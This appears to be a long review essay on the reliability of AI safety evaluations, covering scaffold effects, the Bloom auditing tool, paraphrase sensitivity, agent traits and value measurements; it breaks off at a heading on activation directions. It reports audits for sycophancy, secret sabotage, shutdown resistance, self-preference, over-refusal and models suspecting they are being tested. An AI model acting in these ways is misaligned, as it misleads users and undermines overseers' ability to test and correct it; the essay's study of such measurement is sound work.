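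Gringras registered the main hypotheses in advance and analysed 60,112 responses after exclusions. The largest exclusion removed answers to 2,000 sycophancy prompts that had gone to Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, so the results for that benchmark cover only five models.

Across all benchmarks, 75.9% of direct responses were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% with a critic and 68.6% under map-reduce. Gringras had decided beforehand to treat differences under 2 points as negligible, and ReAct and the critic both fell within that margin. The variance in individual responses, each scored as safe or unsafe, was split as follows.

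| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model-by-benchmark interaction | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold-by-benchmark interaction | 1.5% |
| Model-by-scaffold interaction | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Remainder | 77.6% |

The shares do not add up to exactly 100% because of the missing Gemini data. The benchmark's share mostly reflects how hard the tests are and how each defines a safe answer. When used directly, the models passed 91% of the BBQ questions but only 34% of the sycophancy questions.

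Each model answered each question once per configuration, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it, so much of the remaining 77.6% comes from differences between questions within a benchmark and from each model's particular reactions to them. The share due to chance can't be estimated without repeated samples.

The scaffold's 0.5% share of the variance understates its effect, since map-reduce caused one extra unsafe answer in every 14 questions. The share is small because it compares squared standard deviations. The average safety rates in the four configurations have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, while single safe-or-unsafe results have one of about 44, and (3/44)² is about 0.5%.

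Averaging also hides effects that go in opposite directions. Map-reduce lowered scores on TruthfulQA by 19.3 points and raised them on XSTest and OR-Bench by 8.4 points. On the sycophancy questions, the direction of the effect depended on the model. The table shows the percentage of answers that resisted the user's view.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
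| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 |

Map-reduce changed the overall average by only 0.4 points, although Opus fell by 16.8 points and Llama rose by 18.8. With about 500 questions per model, chance would rarely move a score by more than 6 points. The five models ranked in the same order in the other three configurations, but under map-reduce Opus dropped from first to third, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 38 points to 16.

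The wording of the sub-questions may explain part of this. Gringras searched them for mentions of the user's politics, values or opinions, and found them in half of Opus's sets of sub-questions but only a quarter of Llama's. Opus resisted the user's view in 46.0% of cases without these mentions, close to its direct score, and in 18.7% of cases with them. For Llama, the figures were 35.8% and 12.4%. Gringras did this analysis after the main results, and the cases with and without mentions involve different questions, so the link may not be causal. If it is, Opus looked more sycophantic partly because it copied more of the user's details into its sub-questions.

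### When the test changes the question

Map-reduce also removed the answer options from nearly all the sub-questions, which made the multiple-choice test closer to an open-ended one. When Gringras put the options back for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, Opus recovered 91% of its loss, DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.2 recovered between 40% and 66% of theirs, and Llama recovered none. Much of the apparent fall in safety for the four models other than Llama therefore came from the missing options.

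Question format also matters without a scaffold. In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 matched questions both by choosing from options and in their own words. On the sycophancy questions, resistance rose from 33.7% with options to 53.3% without them. Opus rose from 42.1% to 75.0%, while GPT-5.2 rose only from 57.1% to 60.0%. As a result, GPT-5.2 ranked first with options and Opus ranked first without them. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open ones, so the difference reflects both format and scoring method.

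The scoring method alone can create a result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports that software that looks for typical refusal phrases would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings based on a judge model's scores. In a side test of commercial agent software, a program that searched for a capital letter as the answer mistook the pronoun "I" for one in sentences such as "I can determine that...". This error widened the gap between two products to 48 points, and the gap shrank to 15 when Gringras fixed the program.

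The instructions inside a scaffold can matter more than its structure. Gringras compared chains of four calls that differed only in how strongly they told the model to look for bias. The mildest version changed accuracy on BBQ by less than 4 points in every model. The most forceful version lowered it by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Most of the loss was on questions whose answer was in the passage, where the models became much more likely to reply that they could not tell.

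### Whether one safety score can rank models

Gringras also calculated how well a single score, averaged over all the scaffolds and benchmarks, would rank the models. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The calculation treats the scaffolds and benchmarks as random draws and requires complete data, which ruled out Gemini and left five models.

The estimated *G* of 0.251 is low mainly because the models' relative safety depends on the benchmark. The published figures imply that the models' general levels of safety have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, compared with an error of about 4.5 points in the composite score. The model-by-benchmark interaction made up 58.8% of the variance in this analysis, so adding benchmarks would raise *G* much more than adding scaffolds. Gringras projects a *G* of 0.51 with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks.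 If the estimate of 0.251 is right, reaching 0.80 would take nearly 50 benchmarks, according to the Spearman-Brown formula.

But 0.251 could be far from the true value. To get the interval, Gringras repeated the same step 10,000 times, drawing five models at random from the five, with repeats allowed, and recalculating *G*. Most such draws contain only three or four different models. Opus gave safe answers to 80.5% of all questions and the other four models to between 66.8% and 70.5%, so *G* depends heavily on how often Opus is drawn. *G* also changes with the data and method used. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini, and zero before the exclusions.

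The data are consistent with a *G* of zero, which would mean that the composite ranking gives no information about how the models would rank on other tests. They are also consistent with a *G* of 0.879, which many testers would consider good. They therefore support neither the claim that the composite is reliable nor the claim that such scores are worthless. This uncertainty remains despite sixty thousand responses because they come from so few models. The result does not apply to each benchmark separately, since the order on sycophancy was steady in three of the four configurations.

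### Repeating an audit

Gringras's main experiment cannot show whether a model would act the same way if asked the same question again. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic auditing tool that can repeat both whole audits and single scenarios. A researcher describes a behaviour, and a language model writes scenarios meant to bring it out. A language model then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls. A judge model scores each finished conversation, called a rollout, from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of rollouts that score 7 or more.

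Gupta and colleagues audited 16 models for four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out secret sabotage when told to, resisting shutdown, and favouring their own work when asked to judge neutrally. They ran three suites of 100 rollouts for each model and behaviour. Each model's rate of a given behaviour generally varied little between suites, even though the scenarios could differ.

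Averaging alone would produce some of this stability. If a behaviour appears in 10% of independent rollouts, the rates from suites of 100 will have a standard deviation of only 3 percentage points, even if single conversations are unpredictable. The three suites also used the same behaviour description, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, played the user and judged the results in all of them. A bias in any of these roles would affect every suite and would not show up as variation between them.

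Gupta and colleagues also ran each of 50 scenarios five times. The five scores hardly differed when a scenario's average score was very low or very high, but differed a good deal when it was in the middle. They found the same pattern for ten scenarios with five slightly altered versions each.

Part of this pattern follows from the limits of the scale. No rollout can score below 1 or above 10, so a scenario can average 1 only if every run scores 1. For an average score of μ, the largest possible standard deviation is

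√((μ − 1)(10 − μ)),

which is 4.5 at an average of 5.5, 2.8 at an average of 2, and zero at either end. The variation therefore had to be small for extreme averages.

A middling average score can come from consistent or inconsistent behaviour. If a model did something mildly objectionable in every run, its five scores might all be 5 or 6. Scores of 1, 2, 9, 9 and 9 also average 6, but their standard deviation is about 3.7. The high variation in Bloom is closer to this second pattern, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that small differences in the conversation can lead to either a high or a low score in such scenarios. Some of those differences come from the simulated user, which writes new messages in each run.

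A model can therefore have a stable elicitation rate over 100 scenarios and still be unpredictable in the most finely balanced ones. Refusals can vary in the same way. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often switched between refusing and complying when given the same harmful request with a different random seed or temperature. The 90% agreement between Parikh's repeated runs is compatible with such variation if most of those scenes were clear cases for most models.

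### The judge and the simulated user

Repeated scores can also differ because the judge is inconsistent. When Gupta and colleagues showed judge models the same transcripts five times, the Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably. A tester who used GPT-5 as the judge could mistake its inconsistency for variation in the tested model.

A consistent judge may still be wrong, so the researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand. Of the judges they tried, Opus 4.1 agreed with them most, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The researchers had refined the judging instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised both correlations. In the safety test that Messing analysed, the choice of judge was the largest source of error.

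The researchers tested whether Bloom could detect a known trait by secretly instructing models to behave in odd ways, such as growing more cheerful during a conversation. Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of ten such quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the instructed one.

The result depended on which model played the user. For the growing cheerfulness, the instructed and ordinary models differed by about 6 points with most simulated users, but by only 1 point with GPT-5. A tester who used only GPT-5 as the simulated user might have concluded that the instructed model barely had the trait it had been told to show.

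Changing an audit's settings can also change how models rank. Gupta and colleagues compared four Claude models on self-preference and measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. *W* was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and 0.38 when they varied how much the evaluator reasoned. They call the rankings mostly robust to changes in examples and length.

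That is generous, because Sonnet 4.5 showed the least self-preference under nearly every setting, which alone could account for the higher values of *W*. If one of four models always came last and the other three fell in random order, *W* would average about 0.7. The audit provides good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 differs from the other three models, but very little evidence for ranking those three.

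The tested model's settings also matter. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured itself less when the researchers let it reason more, because it more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry. The weights were the same, so a figure for Sonnet 4's self-preference is incomplete without the reasoning setting.

In the four audits, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 also repeatedly said they suspected they were being tested. Their scores may therefore describe only how they act when they suspect a test, even if the scores are repeatable.

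### Rewording a scenario

Bloom's scenarios change in many ways at once, so they can't show how much the wording alone matters. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested this with paraphrases that kept every morally relevant feature of a scenario. In the most extreme case, how often a model gave a particular verdict differed by 99 percentage points between paraphrases. Eight of the nine models had a spread of more than 50 points on at least one scenario. These are each model's worst results, so a typical paraphrase will matter less. A model's performance on one scenario also didn't predict its performance on another, which is a problem for any ranking based on a few scenarios.

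*Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior* makes a similar claim about a well-known test in which a model works as a trading agent and can use inside information to save its company. Earlier work had shown that how often the model broke the law depended on the pressure it was under and the risk of getting caught. According to the essay, trivial changes of wording can alter the results just as much.

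A small five-day pilot in 2026 tried many more kinds of rewording on 14 models, but its results were noisy. The testers started with seven prompts on honesty, persuasion and sycophancy, and had a language model rewrite them in 26 ways, from adding typos to changing the emotional tone. They ran each original 20 times but each rewording only four times. If a model lies half the time, its measured rate over four runs has a standard error of 25 percentage points.

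Almost no kind of rewording had a consistent effect across models and tests. The exception was that models became more sycophantic when the prompt presented the situation as hypothetical, which arguably changes the prompt's meaning. In the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt changed nearly every model's score more than repeating it did, but this was less clear for honesty and persuasion. The pilot is a good reason to include rewordings in larger tests, but it can't show how large their effect usually is.

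### Choices between competing values

If rewording can change a model's verdict so much, tests of its values need many scenarios. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest such test. It used language models to write more than 300,000 requests in which two reasonable values conflict, then gave them to twelve models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. One request was about whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less. Claude Opus 4 argued for lower prices on grounds of fairness, while GPT-4.1 stressed the need for profit.

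For each request, Claude Opus 4 described what an answer would look like at each point on a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). It then scored the twelve answers by matching them to these descriptions. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, taking the larger figure of the two values. At least two models differed meaningfully on over 220,000 requests. On over 70,000, disagreement was much wider, and some models favoured a value that others opposed.

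The researchers then counted which values each model expressed on the requests with the most disagreement. Claude models put more weight on ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models on efficiency, and Gemini on emotional depth. On other values, such as business effectiveness and social justice, models did not group by developer. Claude models refused more often but usually explained why and suggested alternatives, while OpenAI's o3 was the most likely to refuse without explanation. In Parikh's pressure scenes, models also grouped by developer on some tendencies but not others.

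These averages are good evidence that model families differ, because they are based on tens of thousands of requests. They do not measure how much the families differ in ordinary use, since the researchers wrote the requests to provoke conflict and then selected those on which the models' responses differed most.

The study is also weaker evidence about any single request. Each model has only one score per request, so chance variation in one answer counts as disagreement between models. Bloom's results suggest that such variation is greatest in finely balanced cases, the kind Zhang and colleagues set out to write.

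The measurement also relied heavily on Claude. The list of values came from Claude's conversations, Claude models wrote about two-thirds of the requests, and Claude scored the answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the results. In a related check, three judge models from different companies agreed only moderately on whether OpenAI's models had followed OpenAI's published rules (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

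Some differences between models had little to do with their weights. Claude Opus 4 refused far more biology requests than Claude Sonnet 4, including one for a study plan in synthetic biology. This was mainly because Anthropic ran a separate safety filter on Opus 4. A tester who saw only the replies would probably have concluded that Opus 4 was more cautious.

### Deciding, advising and acting

A model might also apply different values depending on its role. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behaviour, such as taking financial risks, obeying authority or organising work before starting. Each scenario offered two sensible courses of action, so the model could not simply pick the more respectable one. Depending on the scenario, the model decided what it would do itself, advised a user on daily life, recommended a way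 to handle a task, or carried out the task.

The researchers tested nine open models. For each role, they recorded how often a model chose one course over the other in each of the 20 patterns, giving it a profile of 20 percentages. When they split the scenarios for a role into two halves, the two profiles of the same model correlated at 0.933 on average. Between roles, the average correlation was 0.76, ranging from 0.37 to 0.97. Profiles for the two kinds of advice were the most alike, at 0.89, while those for personal decisions and for tasks correlated at 0.63.

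Measurement error explains little of this drop. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a full-length profile has a reliability of 0.963, and correcting for that raises the correlation only from 0.76 to 0.79. For a given model and pattern, the highest and lowest percentages among the four roles were 23.4 points apart on average. Some of that gap is due to chance, because each role had its own limited set of scenarios, but the split-half correlation is too high for chance to explain all of it. A model that is cautious when giving advice may be noticeably less cautious when it does the work itself.

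The correlation of 0.76 measures how closely a model's profile in one role matches its profile in another, so it also doesn't show that models keep the same ranking across roles. If every model avoided unethical risks and liked to plan ahead, each model's profile would be similar from role to role, but it would also be similar to every other model's. To test for stable rankings, Liu and colleagues would need to check whether the models that take the most financial risks when deciding for themselves also take the most when carrying out a task, and repeat this for the other 19 patterns.

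The models also answered questionnaires on the same 20 patterns. Their answers differed from their choices by 22.7 points on average. The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset, which models often reported but rarely did.

### From tests of a model to claims about its use

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, draw a general conclusion from this kind of sensitivity. They write a system's behaviour in use as

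*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*),

where *M* is the model's weights, *S* is the scaffolding, including prompts, memory and tools, and *C* is the context, including the users, the task and any human oversight. Suppose two hospitals use the same model. One passes on its first answer to a question about a drug interaction. The other has software that makes the model ask about allergies and current medication first. The two systems behave differently, but no test of the weights alone could tell them apart. A test of *M* can therefore establish *B* only if *S* and *C* are fixed or make no difference.

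A review of 16 well-known benchmarks found that none scored whether a response helps the user verify it, and only one gave even partial credit for letting users control how the model works. The benchmarks that covered longer interactions each measured different aspects of them.

An experiment with 180 transcripts tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout under four sets of instructions. One set, the "scaffold", asked the model to help users check its answers. With it, Claude's average score for such help rose from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33 under all four sets. Because the scaffold requested the behaviour that the coders scored, the experiment partly measures how well each model follows instructions. With only 15 transcripts for each combination of model and instructions, it could also have missed a modest effect on GPT-4o.

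The logical argument is sound, but it doesn't show how much *S* and *C* matter. If behaviour hardly changed from one scaffold to another, a test of the bare model would still be a good guide. In Gringras's data, ReAct and the critic each changed the average safety rate by less than one point, while map-reduce changed it by seven and moved some models in opposite directions. How far a model-level result carries over therefore depends on the model, the behaviour and the scaffold, and has to be measured.

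Vishwarupe and colleagues propose running every model in the same fixed set of scaffolds and reporting a profile of results instead of one score. They are responding to the objection that only model-level tests are cheap and uniform enough to compare developers. They accept that such tests are useful, but argue that the difficulty of testing whole systems doesn't justify relying on evidence from the wrong level. Their proposal would make comparisons fairer, though a fixed set can still favour the models that suit it, as map-reduce favoured Llama on the sycophancy questions.

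The amount of testing needed also depends on who is making the claim. A company that has settled on one model and one scaffold can test that combination directly, leaving only the users and tasks to vary. A developer's claim about the model itself also covers scaffolds that customers haven't written yet. To support it, the developer would have to test a sample of scaffolds, just as it has to test a sample of prompts.

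## What records of agents at work show

Testers can get evidence from many scaffolds without running every test themselves, because benchmark organisers and researchers already publish records of agents at work. Each record covers one run, in which a model works through a task step by step, calling tools and reading the results. For *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 runs from 21 benchmarks and looked for habits that a model keeps across tasks and scaffolds.

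They discarded runs that were too short to analyse, came from specially fine-tuned models or involved several agents working together. They then took at most 30 runs from each combination of model, scaffold and type of task. This left 27,803 runs, covering 80 models, 50 scaffolds and 12 types of task, such as software engineering, customer service and office work.

### From runs to features

The researchers calculated 318 features of each run. For 211 of them, a language model read each step and labelled up to three short quotes, each with one of ten kinds of behaviour, such as planning, executing or reflecting. These features record how often each kind of behaviour occurred, when it occurred, and which kinds occurred together or followed one another. The other 107 features come from a psychological dictionary that sorts English words into categories, and include the percentage of an agent's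 words that express certainty.

These features depend on the working conditions as well as the model. Almost any agent will plan more in a scaffold that asks for a plan at every step. For each feature, Zhao and colleagues therefore fitted the equation

*y*ᵢ = μ + α(task) + β(scaffold) + γ(model) + *e*ᵢ

and subtracted the task and scaffold effects from run *i*'s score. If a scaffold raises the share of planning by 8 percentage points, a run in that scaffold with 30% planning gets an adjusted score of 22%. The equation needs the model term because some scaffolds are used mostly by models that plan a lot. Without it, the adjustment would attribute those models' planning to the scaffold and remove it.

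The adjustment subtracts the same amount for every model, so if a scaffold makes one model plan more and another plan less, that difference stays in the data. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports a similar effect on sycophancy, which map-reduce changed in opposite directions in different models.

Each feature then had to pass three filters.

| Filter | What the researchers calculated | Minimum | Features left |
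|---|---|---|---|
| Stability within a task | Correlation between the averages from two random halves of each model's runs on a type of task | 0.70 | 179 |
| Consistency across tasks | Correlation between models' averages on one type of task and on another | 0.30 | 118 |
| Ability to tell models apart | Share of the adjusted variance that lies between models (the ICC) | 0.10 | 79 |

The second filter removes habits that distinguish models only in certain kinds of work. For example, if some models ask the most questions in customer service and others ask the most in coding, that habit can pass the first filter but not the second. The second filter's threshold of 0.30 is roughly the ceiling that Mischel reported for people.

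### The six factors

The researchers reduced the 79 features to six factors using factor analysis, which groups features that rise and fall together across models. The first two factors below come from the labelled behaviour and the other four from word counts.

| Factor | What a model with a high score does | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
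| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just observed before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Codex |
| Responsible | Writes as if working with the reader ("we", "please") | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Qwen3.6 27B |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking and uses words like "Great" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | GPT-5.6 Sol |
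| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words like "always" | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 2.0 standard deviations above the average model on the planful factor, and GPT-5.1 scores 2.7 below. In one coding task, GPT-5.1 planned at the start and then ran long batches of commands. A user who wants to approve each action in advance would probably find Sonnet 4.6 easier to supervise.

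The "responsible" factor measures polite, cooperative wording, so a low score doesn't mean a model neglects its duties. The planful and deliberate factors arise partly from how the researchers defined the features. Twenty of the 31 surviving behaviour features count planning or reasoning in some form, and a model that plans often will tend to score high on most of the planning features.

The labels behind these two factors are also rough. When a person labelled 56 of the same steps, agreement with the language model was low (kappa was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning). The language model marked planning in 22 of those steps and the person in only 11. The sample is small, but "planful" may partly measure phrasing that the model mislabels as planning.

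Hidden reasoning may also affect the scores, since some developers don't release everything their models write before acting. OpenAI usually withholds the full reasoning of its commercial models, and most OpenAI models scored below average on the planful factor. But hidden reasoning can't fully explain those low scores, because GPT-4.1, which has no separate reasoning to hide, also scored well below average.

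### How much of the variation lies between models

All 79 features passed the filters, but most of their variation lies within models. The ICC, the share of adjusted variance that lies between models, ranges from 0.10 to 0.49, with a median of 0.20. The use of "we" has the highest ICC, and even there just over half the variance lies between runs of the same model. The behaviour features have a lower median ICC (0.16) than the word features (0.21).

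The variation within models includes randomness, differences between tasks of the same type, each model's own reactions to scaffolds, and labelling mistakes. The analysis doesn't separate these sources.

With an ICC of 0.20, one run gives little information about a model. Suppose a model averages one standard deviation above the typical model on some feature. If the scores are normally distributed, a run from that model will score higher than a run from a typical model only about 64% of the time. But the average of 30 comparable runs would have a reliability of 0.88 by the Spearman-Brown formula. Someone who works with an agent for weeks could therefore form an accurate impression of habits that are hard to see in any one run.

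Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents have stable traits that belong to the underlying model. Their method favours this conclusion because it keeps only features that are stable and differ between models, which excluded 239 of the 318 candidates. The factors therefore describe only the ways in which models differ consistently, which may be a small part of agents' behaviour. The differences in the remaining 79 features are unlikely to be due to chance, since each feature had a split-half reliability of at least 0.85.

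The researchers left out each type of task in turn and repeated the whole analysis on the remaining eleven. Five of the factors reappeared in similar form every time. The absolutist factor changed a great deal without the software-engineering runs and had no counterpart without the dialogue runs. This shows that most of the factors don't depend on any one type of task, but it doesn't measure how well they predict behaviour in a new one. A stricter test would choose the features using some types of task and then measure their ICCs on others.

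Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice in the list of models, under a dated and an undated name that almost certainly refer to the same weights, which allows an unplanned test of repeatability. On five factors, the two entries are 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations apart, less than the roughly 1.1 expected for two models picked at random. On the absolutist factor, they are 3.0 apart (2.38 and −0.66). The two sets of runs may have come from different tasks or scaffolds whose effects the adjustment didn't fully remove. One pair isn't conclusive, but it is another reason to distrust the absolutist scores.

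All the runs come from benchmarks, and 51% of the final sample comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of command-line tasks that Messing also analysed. Such tasks rarely require an agent to decide whose interests come first or what to do with a user's private files. Records of ordinary work are hard for outsiders to obtain. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a few AI companies hold most of the data on real use, and that public datasets lean towards casual conversations.

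### Links with self-reports and release dates

The researchers also compared the factor scores with models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire. The correlations averaged 0.11, ignoring their sign. The published significance levels imply that this comparison covered about 65 models, and with that many, correlations between unrelated scores would average about 0.10 by chance.

Some of the individual correlations are less conclusive. Zhao and colleagues expected extraversion to correlate with the energetic factor, but the correlation was 0.07. With 65 models, the 95% interval is about −0.18 to 0.31, which just includes the 0.30 they cite as typical for people. They also expected a positive correlation between agreeableness and the responsible factor, but it was −0.20. The results agree with Contreras's finding that self-reports barely predicted how people rated models' responses, though response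 bias in the questionnaire could explain part of the mismatch.

The factors were more closely related to release date. Newer models were more planful (a correlation of 0.42) and less responsible (−0.68), energetic (−0.53), talkative (−0.36) and deliberate (−0.24). The researchers suggest, but don't test, that developers now train models to carry out plans tersely instead of making conversation.

Models that planned more also completed more tasks (correlation 0.38). Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that planning directly helps, but newer models tend to plan more and be more capable, which could produce the same correlation. The success rates also aren't adjusted for the difficulty of the benchmarks each model attempted. A better test would vary how much one model plans while keeping its tasks and scaffold the same.

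### Recognising a model by its style

A classifier can combine many weak clues, so it doesn't need a large difference in any one habit to be accurate. The classifier built by Sun and colleagues could therefore recognise models reliably by their writing even if most variation lies within models. Suppose two models' averages on one feature differ by half a standard deviation of the variation within each model. A classifier using only that feature would identify the right model about 60% of the time. With 60 independent features of the same strength, it would be right about 97% of the time.

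The researchers trained the classifier on 10,000 responses from each of five models and tested it on another 1,000 from each, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers then altered the texts to find out which clues the classifier used.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% |
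| Responses paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Responses translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Responses summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Word choice and layout alone are therefore enough to identify which model wrote most texts. Sun and colleagues argue that the models also differ in content, and the results for paraphrases and translations suggest this. But a paraphrase can keep the order of the points, the amount of detail and the kind of opening, which are all matters of manner rather than content. When the researchers had a language model describe the differences, it called ChatGPT's responses detailed and Claude's concise.

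Style appears to be a stable property of a model's weights. The researchers generated responses from one model at five temperatures from 0 to 1, and a classifier identified the temperature only 37.9% of the time, against 20% by chance. Changing the temperature therefore altered the style much less than changing the model did.

Stable style is still weak evidence of stable values. A model might open with "Certainly!" both when it tells a user that 5 × 9 is 45 and when it gives in and says 54. The classifier would recognise the model in both cases, although the model's judgement had changed. Two models might also always give the same honest answer, but in words different enough for the classifier to always tell them apart.

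Training can also transfer style from one model to another. When Sun and colleagues trained two open models on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. Neither experiment tested whether the models' decisions changed along with their wording, so training could give a model the style of a careful assistant without making its decisions as careful.

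### Values in users' conversations

Conversations with real users contain more choices that reveal values. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took 700,000 conversations from one week on Anthropic's Claude.ai and kept the 308,210 that required subjective judgement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the responses in about 91% of the original sample. Another copy of the same model read the conversations and listed the values that the assistant's responses expressed, so no person had to read users' private messages.

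The list grew to 3,307 values, but a few were far more common than the rest. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%, while three-quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than 0.04%. The common values also varied least across tasks, partly because counts of rare values fluctuate more by chance.

Many of the other values Claude expressed depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" was especially common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. This doesn't show that Claude's values changed from one subject to another, since an assistant that always cared about historical accuracy would have little reason to express it when someone asked about a difficult partner. To find a change in values, a researcher would have to compare situations in which the same value was equally relevant.

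The values Claude expressed also varied with the user's. When Claude supported values the user had expressed, it expressed at least one of the same values in about 20% of conversations, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted the user. Huang and colleagues note that this mirroring could be appropriate or sycophantic, and their data don't show which.

Some of the labels describe the task more than the model. If a user asks for a prayer, the response will express religious devotion, whatever the assistant's own tendencies. In a check of 80 conversations, human reviewers accepted 98.8% of the extracted lists of Claude's values, but they were judging lists they had been shown. The researchers didn't measure whether two people would independently have found the same values.

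In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* compared Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in 309,815 conversations, divided about equally among the models and 20 languages. The researchers condensed a long list of values into four axes: deference against caution, warmth against rigor, depth against brevity, and candor against execution. After they adjusted for the task, the topic and the values each user expressed, the four axes captured about 15% of the remaining variation, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

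On the first axis, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 standard deviations towards deference, Opus 4.6 averaged 0.09 towards deference, and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 towards caution. These averages imply that the choice of model accounts for only about 3% of the variance on that axis. If scores are normally distributed, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time. Each average comes from roughly 100,000 conversations, which is enough to detect differences this small.

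That 3% isn't directly comparable with the median ICC of 0.20 for agents. Three models from one developer probably differ less than 80 models from many developers, and labelling errors would lower the share further. Users also chose which model to talk to, and adjusting for the topic can't remove every difference in what they wanted.

The profiles match Anthropic's own descriptions of the models, such as Sonnet 4.6 being warm. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the method measures something real. The Decoder points out that this is not an independent check. Sonnet 4.6 also assigned the value labels, so its tendencies may have affected the scores for all three models.

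Language shifted the values too, most clearly on the axis from warmth to rigor. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. Because the weights are the same, this is within-model variation, although uneven training data may have caused it. Anthropic tested the labelling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. According to The Decoder, it could not rule out that some of the difference came from the labels.

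## Drift in long conversations and measurements inside the network

Anthropic's records show that Claude's values shift with the user's language, but replies alone can't show what changed inside the model. When a model's weights are public, researchers can measure the network's internal activity as it writes, which can help explain why the same weights behave differently from one conversation to the next.

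### How a direction can represent a trait

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 64 in Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and 80 in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. At each layer, the network computes several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations depend on the text so far.

Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. To find the direction that corresponds to a trait, researchers record the activations while the model shows the trait and while it doesn't, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. They can then measure how far along that direction any new response lies. For activations *h* and a direction *v* of length 1, this position is

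*h* · *v* = Σᵢ *h*ᵢ*v*ᵢ.

Suppose a network had only two numbers per token, which averaged (5, 1) when it answered as the default assistant and (1, 4) when it played other characters. The difference is (4, −3), which has length 5, so *v* = (0.8, −0.6). The default average lies at 3.4 along this direction and the role-playing average at −1.6. A response with average activations (3, 2) lies at 1.2, slightly closer to the default average.

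Such a direction might only be correlated with the trait. Researchers check this by steering, which means adding a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model writes. If the trait becomes stronger or weaker as expected, the direction has some causal influence on it.

### The Assistant Axis

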